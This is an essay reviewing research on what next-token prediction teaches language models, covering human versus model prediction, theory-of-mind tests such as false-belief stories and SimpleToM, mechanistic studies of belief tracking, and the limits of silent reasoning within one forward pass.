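*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and McLean, 2022) found that people did worse than even GPT-3 Ada, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, on two measures of prediction. In one experiment, people read the beginning of a text from the web and guessed the next token. They were right about 29% of the time. In another, they judged how likely each of two possible tokens was, and the researchers used their answers to estimate a human perplexity. If predicting text well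 required reasoning at every level of skill, we might expect people to be good at it.

This is consistent with Shannon's finding that volunteers guessed up to 80% of letters correctly, because most letters come in the middle of a word the reader has already recognized, while a token is often a whole new word. The task is also unnatural for people. They have little practice at it, and Mahoney noted that their estimates are noisy.

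Ada was still a much worse reasoner than the people it beat. It was trained on far more text than any of them had read, so it could better predict names, set phrases, formatting and the conventions of particular kinds of website, which make up much of ordinary text. The people could follow arguments that Ada couldn't, but this would have helped them on only a small share of the tokens.

So matching human performance at prediction doesn't show that a model reasons as well as people do. Ada shows why Branwen also required a model to match people on every string, not just on average. Loss can rank similar models trained on similar text, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison, but a person and a language model predict using such different mixtures of skills that we can learn little from their average losses about which one reasons better.

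### Why nobody knew which skill would come when

When OpenAI published its curve, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as Don't Worry About the Vase reports. Branwen had asked the same question after GPT-3 and had no answer. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges, including that perplexity is detached from tests of what a model can do and that its lowest possible value is unknown. Without knowing the lowest possible loss, nobody can tell how much of the remaining loss comes from missing skills and how much from things that no model could predict.

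Average loss also doesn't show what a model got better at. A model could lower its loss by 0.02 bits per token by learning more names or by learning to follow longer arguments, and the loss curve would look the same. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how average loss can mislead: a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens that appear in the text.

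A small change in the average loss can also make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and it never corrects them, it completes the proof 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. If the model's probabilities match its success rate, this improvement lowers the loss by about 0.14 bits per step. But if only one token in a thousand is a step of this kind, the average loss falls by 0.00014 bits per token, too little to see on OpenAI's chart.

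On multiple-choice tests, a model can predict the right answer better and still score worse, because the score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, its loss on that answer falls by 1 bit. But if it also raises the probability of a wrong option from 8% to 25%, it switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

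Forecasts work better when researchers focus on a particular test and can see smaller models improve on it. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used a series of small models to forecast how models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would score on eight standard tests. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, partly because scores varied a lot between copies of the same model saved at nearby points in training. Despite his criticisms, Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

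But researchers can make this kind of forecast only after models have made some early progress on the task. When every available model fails completely, as all of them once did at proving major open conjectures, the scores have no trend to extend, and researchers can't use the loss curve to work out how far away the first success is.

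## Have language models learned to track what other people believe?

Researchers have to test for each skill separately, because a falling loss doesn't show which skills a model has gained. Prediction might well teach theory of mind, since a character's next words or actions depend on what the character believes, even if the belief is false.

### The word that depends on a belief

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a test story that goes roughly like this. Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back to read some more, and the last sentence begins "Sean goes to get the book from the". The next word should be "box", although the book is now in the basket.

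Suppose one model tracks only where things are, and gives "basket" a probability of 90% and "box" 10%. Its loss on "box" is 3.32 bits. A second model also tracks what Sean has seen and gives "box" 90%, so its loss is 0.15 bits. Tracking Sean's belief lowers the loss on this word by 3.17 bits.

In another version of the story, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the right word is "basket". A model that had learned only that people in such stories look in the wrong place would incur a loss of 3.32 bits on that word. Both versions mention each container twice, so counting mentions doesn't help either.

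Many plots, apologies and arguments arise from mistaken beliefs, though few texts are about misplaced books. In PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, said that a model must represent the psychological processes behind people's words to predict those words. He concluded that language models are "in essence, models of the human mind". The first statement is a version of the requirement claim. The second goes much further, since a model could predict what Sean will do by a method very unlike the one people use.

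### How much can language alone teach?

The question also interests psychologists because it bears on how children come to understand that beliefs can differ from the facts. According to one theory, children learn this partly by hearing people use words like "think" and "know". The alternatives are that the ability is innate or comes from dealing with people. A language model has no social life and no built-in idea of a person, so anything it can do shows what can be learned from language statistics, at least in principle.

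Trott and colleagues wrote 12 new stories in 16 versions each. They varied whether the character saw the object move, which container the text mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is or only where he goes to get it. GPT-3 gave the right container the higher probability in 74.5% of the 192 passages. People, who each completed a single passage, named the right one 82.7% of the time.

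The human score covers only 613 of the 1,156 people who took part. Most of the others failed a question about where the object was. If we count everyone who named one of the two containers, people scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. But three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither container, which suggests that many of the excluded people weren't paying attention.

The team also tested whether GPT-3's probabilities could fully explain people's answers. Predictions of those answers based on GPT-3's probabilities clearly improved when they also included whether Sean had seen the move. People were therefore using something that GPT-3 hadn't learned, even though it was trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard.

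The GPT-3 model in these results had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions. When Trott and colleagues compared several versions by their most probable next word, the large base model was right on 60.4% of items and the fine-tuned one on 73.4%. Only the base model's score measures what pretraining achieved. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, so we can't credit the whole difference to fine-tuning.

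### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

In early 2023, Kosinski reported much more striking results in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of his 40 false-belief tasks, a performance similar to that of children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, similar to six-year-olds.

Half of the tasks had the same plot as the story about Sean. In the other half, someone finds a container with a misleading label. For instance, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. The model has to predict both that she will find popcorn when she opens the bag and that she believes it holds chocolate until then.

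Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, suspected that the model was repeating a familiar pattern. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made small changes to two of the stories so that the character should no longer be mistaken. GPT-3.5, the best model Kosinski had tested, still predicted a false belief every time.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer |
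| --- | --- |
| Sam's bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her there is popcorn inside | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| John's cat is in a see-through container when he comes home | 94% |
| The cat is on top of a container, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
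| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it has memorized its times tables rather than conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying.

The wording of the final sentence also mattered. The last row of the table shows how GPT-3.5 completed "Mark thinks that the cat is in the". When the sentence was "Mark will look for the cat in the", the wrong answer fell from 99% to 54%. Trott and colleagues had already found that GPT-3 leaned towards the false location after "thinks". This makes sense, because English speakers tend to say that someone "thinks" something when they suspect it isn't true. Some of the apparent success on false-belief tasks may therefore have come from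 the word "thinks".

Even an extra space could change the result. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman reported that the model also failed the transparent-bag story on a different sentence, about what Sam loves eating. The story turned out to contain an accidental double space. GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate with the double space and popcorn without it.

Kosinski then revised the tasks and made the scoring much stricter. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) gave each false-belief story three controls in which the character should be right. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. In another, the label is correct, and in the third, her cousin tells her what is in the bag. The false-belief story and its controls each also had a reversed version, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of these eight stories came with one question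 about the facts and one about the character's belief, so a model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task.

GPT-3.5, which Kosinski calls GPT-3-davinci-003, had solved 90% of the original tasks. Its score fell to 60% after he revised the stories and to 20% after he added the controls. GPT-4, which was new at the time, fell only from 95% to 75%, about what six-year-old children score on ordinary false-belief tasks. It solved 90% of the tasks with labelled containers and 60% of those with moved objects.

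A model can score about 20% while getting most individual answers right. If it got each answer right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would solve only $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%, of the tasks. Someone who picked between the two words at random would solve one in 65,536. The strict scoring makes GPT-4's result hard to explain by luck or by a simple rule such as "the character is always wrong".

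Kosinski replied to Ullman that eight failures on variations of two tasks can't establish how often a model fails. He also suggested that a model might not know what "transparent" implies, and would then fail the altered story even if it had theory of mind. That may explain the failures with see-through containers, but it can't explain the failure on the story in which Sam writes the label.

We can learn little about pretraining alone from these results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both been through post-training. GPT-1 and GPT-2, which solved none of the tasks, had not, but they were also far smaller, so we can't tell whether size or post-training made the difference.

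### People fail some of the alterations too

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on several tests. The models and the people were nearly perfect on standard false-belief stories, including new ones. The GPT models did badly on Ullman's altered stories. The 757 people who took the same test also failed on half of the alterations, although both sides had assumed that an adult would find them easy. The models still did significantly worse than the people.

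GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognizing irony, hints and misdirection. It did poorly only on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realizing it. In one story, Jill has just bought and hung new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't include that information.

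They then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every answer right. So it could work out what Lisa knew but had avoided giving a definite answer. Strachan and colleagues suspect this was caused by the measures developers use to make chatbots cautious. If so, a chatbot's wrong answer may reflect its post-training rather than what it learned from predicting text.

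Llama 2 showed the opposite problem. It scored higher than people on the faux pas test, but follow-up questions suggested that it simply tended to say characters didn't know things. The right answer to the key question was always "no", so this bias could produce a high score without any understanding of what the characters knew.

### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

Most of these tests ask about beliefs directly, which may prompt a model to think about them. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses everyday stories that leave the reader to infer that a character doesn't know something. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside in the supermarket and walks to the till. The model must then say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

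Three people checked each of these 1,147 stories. A model that guessed would get about 50% on each question. The table shows some of the 21 models, with scores from the study's 2026 update.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
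| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it then usually judged her as if she did. It scored 15.3% on the last question, far below chance, so it must have been making the same mistake consistently.

The high scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The smallest Llama model seems to do something like this, scoring 91.8% on the first question and 22.1% on the second. Kosinski designed controls to detect this habit, but SimpleToM has no matching stories in which Mary knows about the mould.

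Writing out its reasoning didn't always help a model. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbour would want to stay safe once he knew or suspected there was a snake, and gave the same wrong answer. Across all the stories, thinking step by step raised GPT-4o's score on the second question only from 49.5% to 62.8%.

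Reminding a model of its own first answer helped much more. When Gu and colleagues included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earlier answer that Mary didn't know, its score on predicting what she would do rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score on judging whether her behavior was reasonable rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. So the model could make the inference but often didn't without the reminder. GPT-4o's score on the judgment question rose only to 42.2%.

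The second question matters most for the argument about prediction, because a story is far more likely to continue with Mary paying or complaining than with a statement about what she knows. A model that answers correctly about her knowledge but predicts that she will report the mould has learned the part of the skill that is less useful for predicting text.

But the models' mistakes may have another explanation. Writers seldom mention mouldy chips for no reason, so a reader might expect somebody to find them. Developers also train chatbots to be alert to danger, which could make the models more likely to choose calling animal control. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have helped in the healthcare stories, where models predicted behaviour unusually well, by making them more alert to health and drugs. All of these models were finished products or close to it, so the test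 doesn't isolate what they learned from predicting the next token.

The newest model in the table, GPT-5, came out in 2025. Much stronger models have replaced it since, so these scores don't show the limit of what current models can do. But scores didn't rise with every new model before then. GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview, an older model from the same company, on both of the harder questions.

A study by the Yale psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-4o. It came close to people's judgments on a simple theory-of-mind task but failed on another task with the same logic. Its predictions of what people would do also fit poorly with the beliefs and desires it attributed to them. The two kinds of answer should agree if GPT-4o used a single model of other minds to produce both.

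### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that the two sides of this dispute had been asking different questions. Researchers who say that models have theory of mind usually mean that the models give the same answers as people, while those who deny it usually mean that models don't arrive at the answers in the same way.

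They compare this with a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows it recognizes itself by touching a mark on its own face. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for chimpanzees. Similarly, a model could pass a false-belief test without using the ability the test measures in children.

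Hu and colleagues want researchers to study the computation models perform. But the claim that models have learned to track beliefs doesn't require them to use the same method as people. A general procedure for working out what any character believes would be enough, as long as it worked in new situations.

The critique also lists ways a test can mislead. If someone moves Anne's fork from the kitchen to the bedroom, a model may predict that she will look in the kitchen only because that's where forks usually are. Companies may also train their models on published failures. The model then passes the old trick questions without getting better at new ones. This is a reason to prefer models that researchers can download and keep unchanged.

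A test can also be unfair to the model. Suppose a story adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. Someone watching Sam would think nothing of this, but a reader will wonder why the writer mentioned it and may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. Ullman's story about Mark has a similar problem. It states that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away, which hints that something happened.

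Harder tests make this worse, because a model can fail them for more reasons. Meta's ExploreToM, for example, generates deliberately difficult stories. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on them was no higher than 9%, and that Llama 3.1 70B's fell as low as 0%. These scores show that the stories are difficult, but we can't tell whether the difficulty lies in tracking the characters' beliefs or in following a complicated plot without knowing how people do on them.

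*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a published reply to Kosinski, recommends borrowing from research on animals. Biologists have spent decades trying to tell whether a chimpanzee understands what a rival can see or has just learned which situations go badly. No single experiment settles this, so they vary the situation and rule out one simpler explanation after another. Kosinski's controls exclude some simple rules a model might have used, but not the possibility that it has learned many separate associations.

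### The same stories on base models

Trott's team has since repeated its experiment in a way that avoids several of these problems. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the original 192 passages to 41 downloadable models, including base models and fine-tuned versions of them, and compared their results with those of the same 613 people. Each model only had to give a probability for the next word.

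For 14 of the 41 models, what the character had seen made a statistically reliable difference to the probabilities, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was only 56.4%. The best model scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 four years earlier and below the 82.7% that humans scored.

The base version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, which had no instruction tuning, was among the models with the top score, alongside its fine-tuned versions. Across all the models, neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text made a significant difference, but size did. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) also finds that the ability depends on scale.

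Size doesn't fully explain how well the models did, because the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 did worse than the smaller one. The team also tested seven larger models, including base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. What the character had seen affected the answers of all seven, but the best model scored only 73.4%.

The completion format may have held the fine-tuned models back, since they had learned to answer questions. So the researchers asked them directly where the character thinks the object is. The models' average score rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve.

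People, like GPT-3, lean towards the false location when a sentence says what someone "thinks", and the size of this effect in people is in the middle of the models' range. But what the character has actually seen affects people more than it affects any of the 41 models. Ordinary text alone seems to teach these models what the word "thinks" suggests, but only part of how to follow someone's knowledge through a story.

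This is the most direct evidence on what prediction teaches about beliefs. It supports a modest form of the learning claim, that some base models learn to take account of what a character has seen, but less reliably than people do. It doesn't show whether much larger base models do better, because the companies that build the best models don't release the base versions. Trott and colleagues expect the best closed models to score higher.

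It also can't show which texts the ability came from. Some of the models' training data is public, so researchers could search it for similar stories, or retrain a model without text about mental states and see which abilities it loses.

### How a network keeps track of who knows what

Zhu and colleagues reported in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) that simple probes could read a character's belief from a model's internal activity, and that changing this activity changed the model's answers to theory-of-mind questions. The second result suggests that the model uses the information, but neither result explains how it computes the belief.

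Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps. Their stories are very simple. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing, and the model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup. In Llama 3 70B, the network seems to do this:

1. It labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
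2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the person and container that go with it, "second person" and "second container".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it carries their labels to the end of the text and looks back for the drink stored with the same two labels. This gives it a reference to "the second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
4. It uses that reference to look back again and fetch the word.

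The evidence for the last two steps comes from an experiment with a second story. This story used different drinks and had the people and containers in the opposite order, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The team copied the network's activity at the end of this story into its run on the original one.

If the network were already carrying the answer itself, the model should now answer "tea". It did when the researchers copied the activity from beyond layer 56. But when they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". That is the first drink in the original story, so it is what the model should answer if the copied activity meant "the first drink", even though it is wrong for both stories. It's hard to see how a model that relied on loose associations between words would produce it.

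In a story where Bob can see what Carla does, the network adds another label for who is watching whom. It uses this label to look up what Carla did and add it to what Bob knows. This comes closer to theory of mind than the first part, which would work equally well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?"

Prakash and colleagues give a plausible reason why training would produce this method. Many different questions could follow a story, so a model can't prepare an answer to every one while processing it. Storing each fact with labels that make it easy to find is more efficient. This fits well with Rofin and colleagues' finding that models compute things early because those things help with later tokens.

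The main stories are a limited test of belief, however, because a character who hasn't seen something has no false belief about it, and the correct answer is "unknown". Sean's case is harder because he believes something definite that is no longer true. The researchers report that the mechanism also works on BigToM, a set of stories in which a character may or may not notice that something has changed. They studied only examples that the model got right, so the results show how it succeeds but don't explain why it sometimes fails.

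*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* builds on this work and examines how a network keeps a belief separate from the facts. According to the study, the network holds both in the same internal slot but routes information through it differently. It reuses the slot for beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Sean believes. On this account, a model doesn't need a separate copy of the world for every character.

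Wu and colleagues found in *How large language models encode theory-of-mind* (2025) that disturbing a very small share of a model's parameters was enough to lower its theory-of-mind scores. The same change also damaged its general understanding of language and its ability to locate information in a text. These parameters therefore seem to be part of the ordinary machinery for keeping track of what a text says, rather than a separate module for thinking about minds. The look-up method would also lead us to expect this.

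All three models that Prakash and colleagues studied had been instruction-tuned, so their experiments can't show that prediction alone produced the mechanism. It may well have existed before the tuning, though. In Trott and colleagues' 2026 study, the next-word probabilities of the base version of Llama 3 70B already depended on what the character had seen.

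## How much can a model reason without writing anything down?

In the latest false-belief experiments, base models had to give a probability for the next word without writing anything first. If they kept track of what Sean had seen, they did it within a single forward pass of the network. How much a model can reason this way depends on how many steps fit into one forward pass and on whether training teaches the network to use them.

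### Most text leaves out the working

Suppose a travel blog contains the sentence "The bill came to £84, so the six of us paid £14 each". The writer divided 84 by 6 but didn't write the division down. A model that can't divide might spread its probability evenly over 20 plausible amounts, which gives it a loss of 4.32 bits on "14". Learning to divide would remove nearly all of that loss.

The model can't write out the division first, because the training text is fixed and the next token is "14". If it gave a high probability to a token that would begin the working, it would have less left for "14" and its loss would go up. It can lower the loss only by having the answer by the end of the forward pass. People work out a great deal before they write, so pretraining consistently pushes the network to reason without writing out the steps.

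*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains that this pressure comes with poor guidance. If a text shows its steps, the model has to predict each one, so training corrects each step, but if the text shows only the answer, training corrects only the answer. The loss is the same whether the network divided 84 by 6 or remembered the result.

### How many steps fit in a forward pass?

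Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what the layers below it computed, both at the same token and at earlier ones. So the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. A longer prompt lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

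Writing adds steps because each new token is fed back into the first layer. A network with 60 layers that answers immediately does 60 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes 500 tokens of working first, it can do about 30,000.

Computer scientists have made this limit precise by comparing a transformer that answers immediately with a class of circuits called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These circuits are built from AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates (a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1). A gate can have any number of inputs, and the circuit can get wider as the problem gets larger, but its depth must stay the same. Under fairly realistic assumptions about numerical precision, everything a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends this result to far higher precision than any real network uses, so the limit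 doesn't seem to come from rounding.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) considers a problem in which the input is a list of direct links, such as ferry routes between islands, and the question is whether you can get from one particular island to another. Unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is wrong, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer this correctly for maps of every size without writing anything down.

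In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what written steps add to what a transformer can compute. The table follows the summary in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), which covers their results and related ones. The theorems are about idealized transformers. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input.

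| Tokens of working | What the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | Every problem solvable in time proportional to $n$, and none that needs more than about $n^2$ |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

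So in theory, written tokens help a lot only when their number grows with the size of the problem. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues, who showed that writing out steps lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve inherently sequential problems that would otherwise need more layers as they got larger.

These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit while the network stays the same size. They don't establish the problem size at which a particular network runs out of steps. Balesni and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how much the bounds matter for frontier models with more than a hundred layers.

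Many problems that look sequential can be solved partly in parallel. You can add eight numbers one at a time in seven steps, or in three rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of pairs, then the last two sums. Similarly, in the ferry problem, the network can first record which islands are within two crossings of each other, then use that to find which are within four, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for journeys of 1,024 crossings, but the network has to keep track of every pair of islands at once.

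The theorems also concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters, but gradient descent may not find that setting. In practice, networks can fail at two steps of reasoning even when they have dozens more layers than they need.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

The best-known example of silent planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it finish the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

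A model could write such a line without planning, by starting with anything plausible and looking for a rhyme at the last word. To find out whether the model planned ahead, the researchers broke its internal activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable thing such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

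They then changed those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The changes affected the earlier words in the line as well as the last one. This is difficult to explain unless the model was using the planned word to build the line.

The result shows that planning happens in at least some cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that pretraining taught it to plan. But rhymed verse in the training text probably contributed, because knowing where a line is going makes its first word easier to predict and its last word much easier.

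### On purpose or by accident?

A network could contain information about later words just because that information helps predict the next word, without preparing for the later ones. A model that has read "The capital of France" has to represent France to predict that "is" or "has" could come next, and the same representation will help it predict "Paris" one token later.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this the breadcrumbs explanation in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The alternative is pre-caching, or computing something now only because it will help later. To distinguish the two, they trained networks "myopically", by blocking the training signal from later tokens. Myopic training doesn't reward pre-caching, so if a myopic network does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must have been useful.

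The researchers first built a task that calls for calculating values before they are needed. At each position, the network receives a random number $x$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the right output is $x$. If it's on, the right output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines all at once is hard for a small network, so the sensible method is to calculate each one when its number arrives and add them up if the switch comes on.

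Two-layer networks learned to do this. A probe found $\sin(10x)$ in the activity at the position where $x$ appeared, even though the network had no immediate use for it. They learned it even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that any given sine had a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of never being needed. At that setting, the ordinary network's error was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10. A program that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic network had learned very little.

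On real text, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in language models about the size of GPT-2, and concluded that such models mostly leave breadcrumbs. But pre-caching mattered more in larger models, and was not negligible in a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters.

This is slightly at odds with the later experiment by Rofin and colleagues, in which a similar block clearly raised small models' loss on children's stories. The two teams used different models and text. Wu and colleagues stress that the amount of pre-caching depends on both, so there may be no single answer for all language models.

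Rofin and colleagues also looked at Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. They trained a linear layer to predict tokens several places ahead from the model's internal activity, then checked which features it relied on. The features that pre-caching contributed to most were less useful than features the model had learned for predicting the next token. They should have been the most useful if looking ahead depended mainly on pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that most of a model's apparent foresight comes from breadcrumbs.

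I don't think this conflicts with the rhyme. The test averages over ordinary text, most of which doesn't rhyme, and covers only a few tokens ahead, while "rabbit" was seven words away. A network could leave breadcrumbs nearly all the time and still plan when a rhyme requires it.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that how far ahead a network plans depends on the task. The researchers measured how much information a network's computation before its first output token contained about the tokens that followed. In networks trained on strings from an artificial grammar, where each symbol depends mostly on its neighbours, this information was mainly about the next few tokens. Networks trained to find paths also had a good deal of information about later steps, even when they were trained only on next-token prediction. However, Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding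 task shows that networks trained this way don't always learn to plan when they need to.

### Two facts and one question

Questions that combine two facts give a cleaner test of silent reasoning. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two steps, identifying the performer as John Lennon and then recalling that his spouse was Yoko Ono. If the model has to answer immediately, it must find "John Lennon" internally and use it to look up the second fact.

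People have probably written "Yoko Ono" near "Imagine" thousands of times, so a model could get the answer without first identifying Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, excludes questions where the names at the start and end of the chain might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues went further by testing models on invented facts.

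They invented 693 groups of three names, such as Russ, who is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the groups, the training data also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. They then tested the models on the two-step questions for the other 243 groups.

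The models knew the individual facts and could combine them well if they wrote out the steps. But when they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, the loss on the right city was about as high as the loss on a city picked at random from the other answers.

One possible reason is that the facts are stored in the wrong order. If the network retrieves the fact that Russ's spouse is Hay in layer 20, but Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs. This can't be the full explanation, because if facts were scattered at random, about half would be in the right order and accuracy should have been around 50%. To test it, the team trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed. Rewarding the network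 for representing "Hay" partway through didn't help either, because it learned to do so only for the training questions.

But the model got some answers right when the set-up changed slightly, so that both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt among ten unrelated groups.

It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B only that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model gave the invented fact correctly over 99% of the time, the real one about 65% of the time, and the answer to the combined question about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, it could give both facts in about 64% of cases, and it combined them correctly in a little under a third of those. No document could have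 linked the fictional person to the creator of Scala, so the model was reasoning silently, though not very reliably, rather than recalling the answer from memory.

### Saying a name and reading it

To explain why two invented facts are so much harder than one, Balesni and colleagues suggested that the network holds the middle name in the wrong form for the second lookup. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce "Hay" as output, but looking up Hay's birthplace requires the form the network uses when it reads the name. The two forms may differ, and training on the facts separately does nothing to make them match. Writing "Hay" down solves the problem because the network then reads the name back in.

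Later studies support this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) looked inside networks that failed and found that the lower layers represented the middle entity correctly. The upper layers had learned the second fact mainly as something to output and didn't use it for further reasoning. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) also attributes the failure to the way fine-tuning stores a fact. When the researchers stored new facts in the form the model reads, it combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew.

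*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found a fix that changes only the training data. The researchers added examples that map each middle entity to itself, as if the text said "Hay is Hay". In artificial settings, this was enough for the networks to start combining facts. The added examples carry no information, but they force the network to connect its input version of "Hay" with its output version.

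*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that a version of the failure also occurs in a simplified transformer, where learning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately doesn't enable the model to go straight from A to C. Whether next-token prediction teaches the inference depends on details of the text that a human reader would hardly notice, as with Detkov and Thomson's missing middle states.

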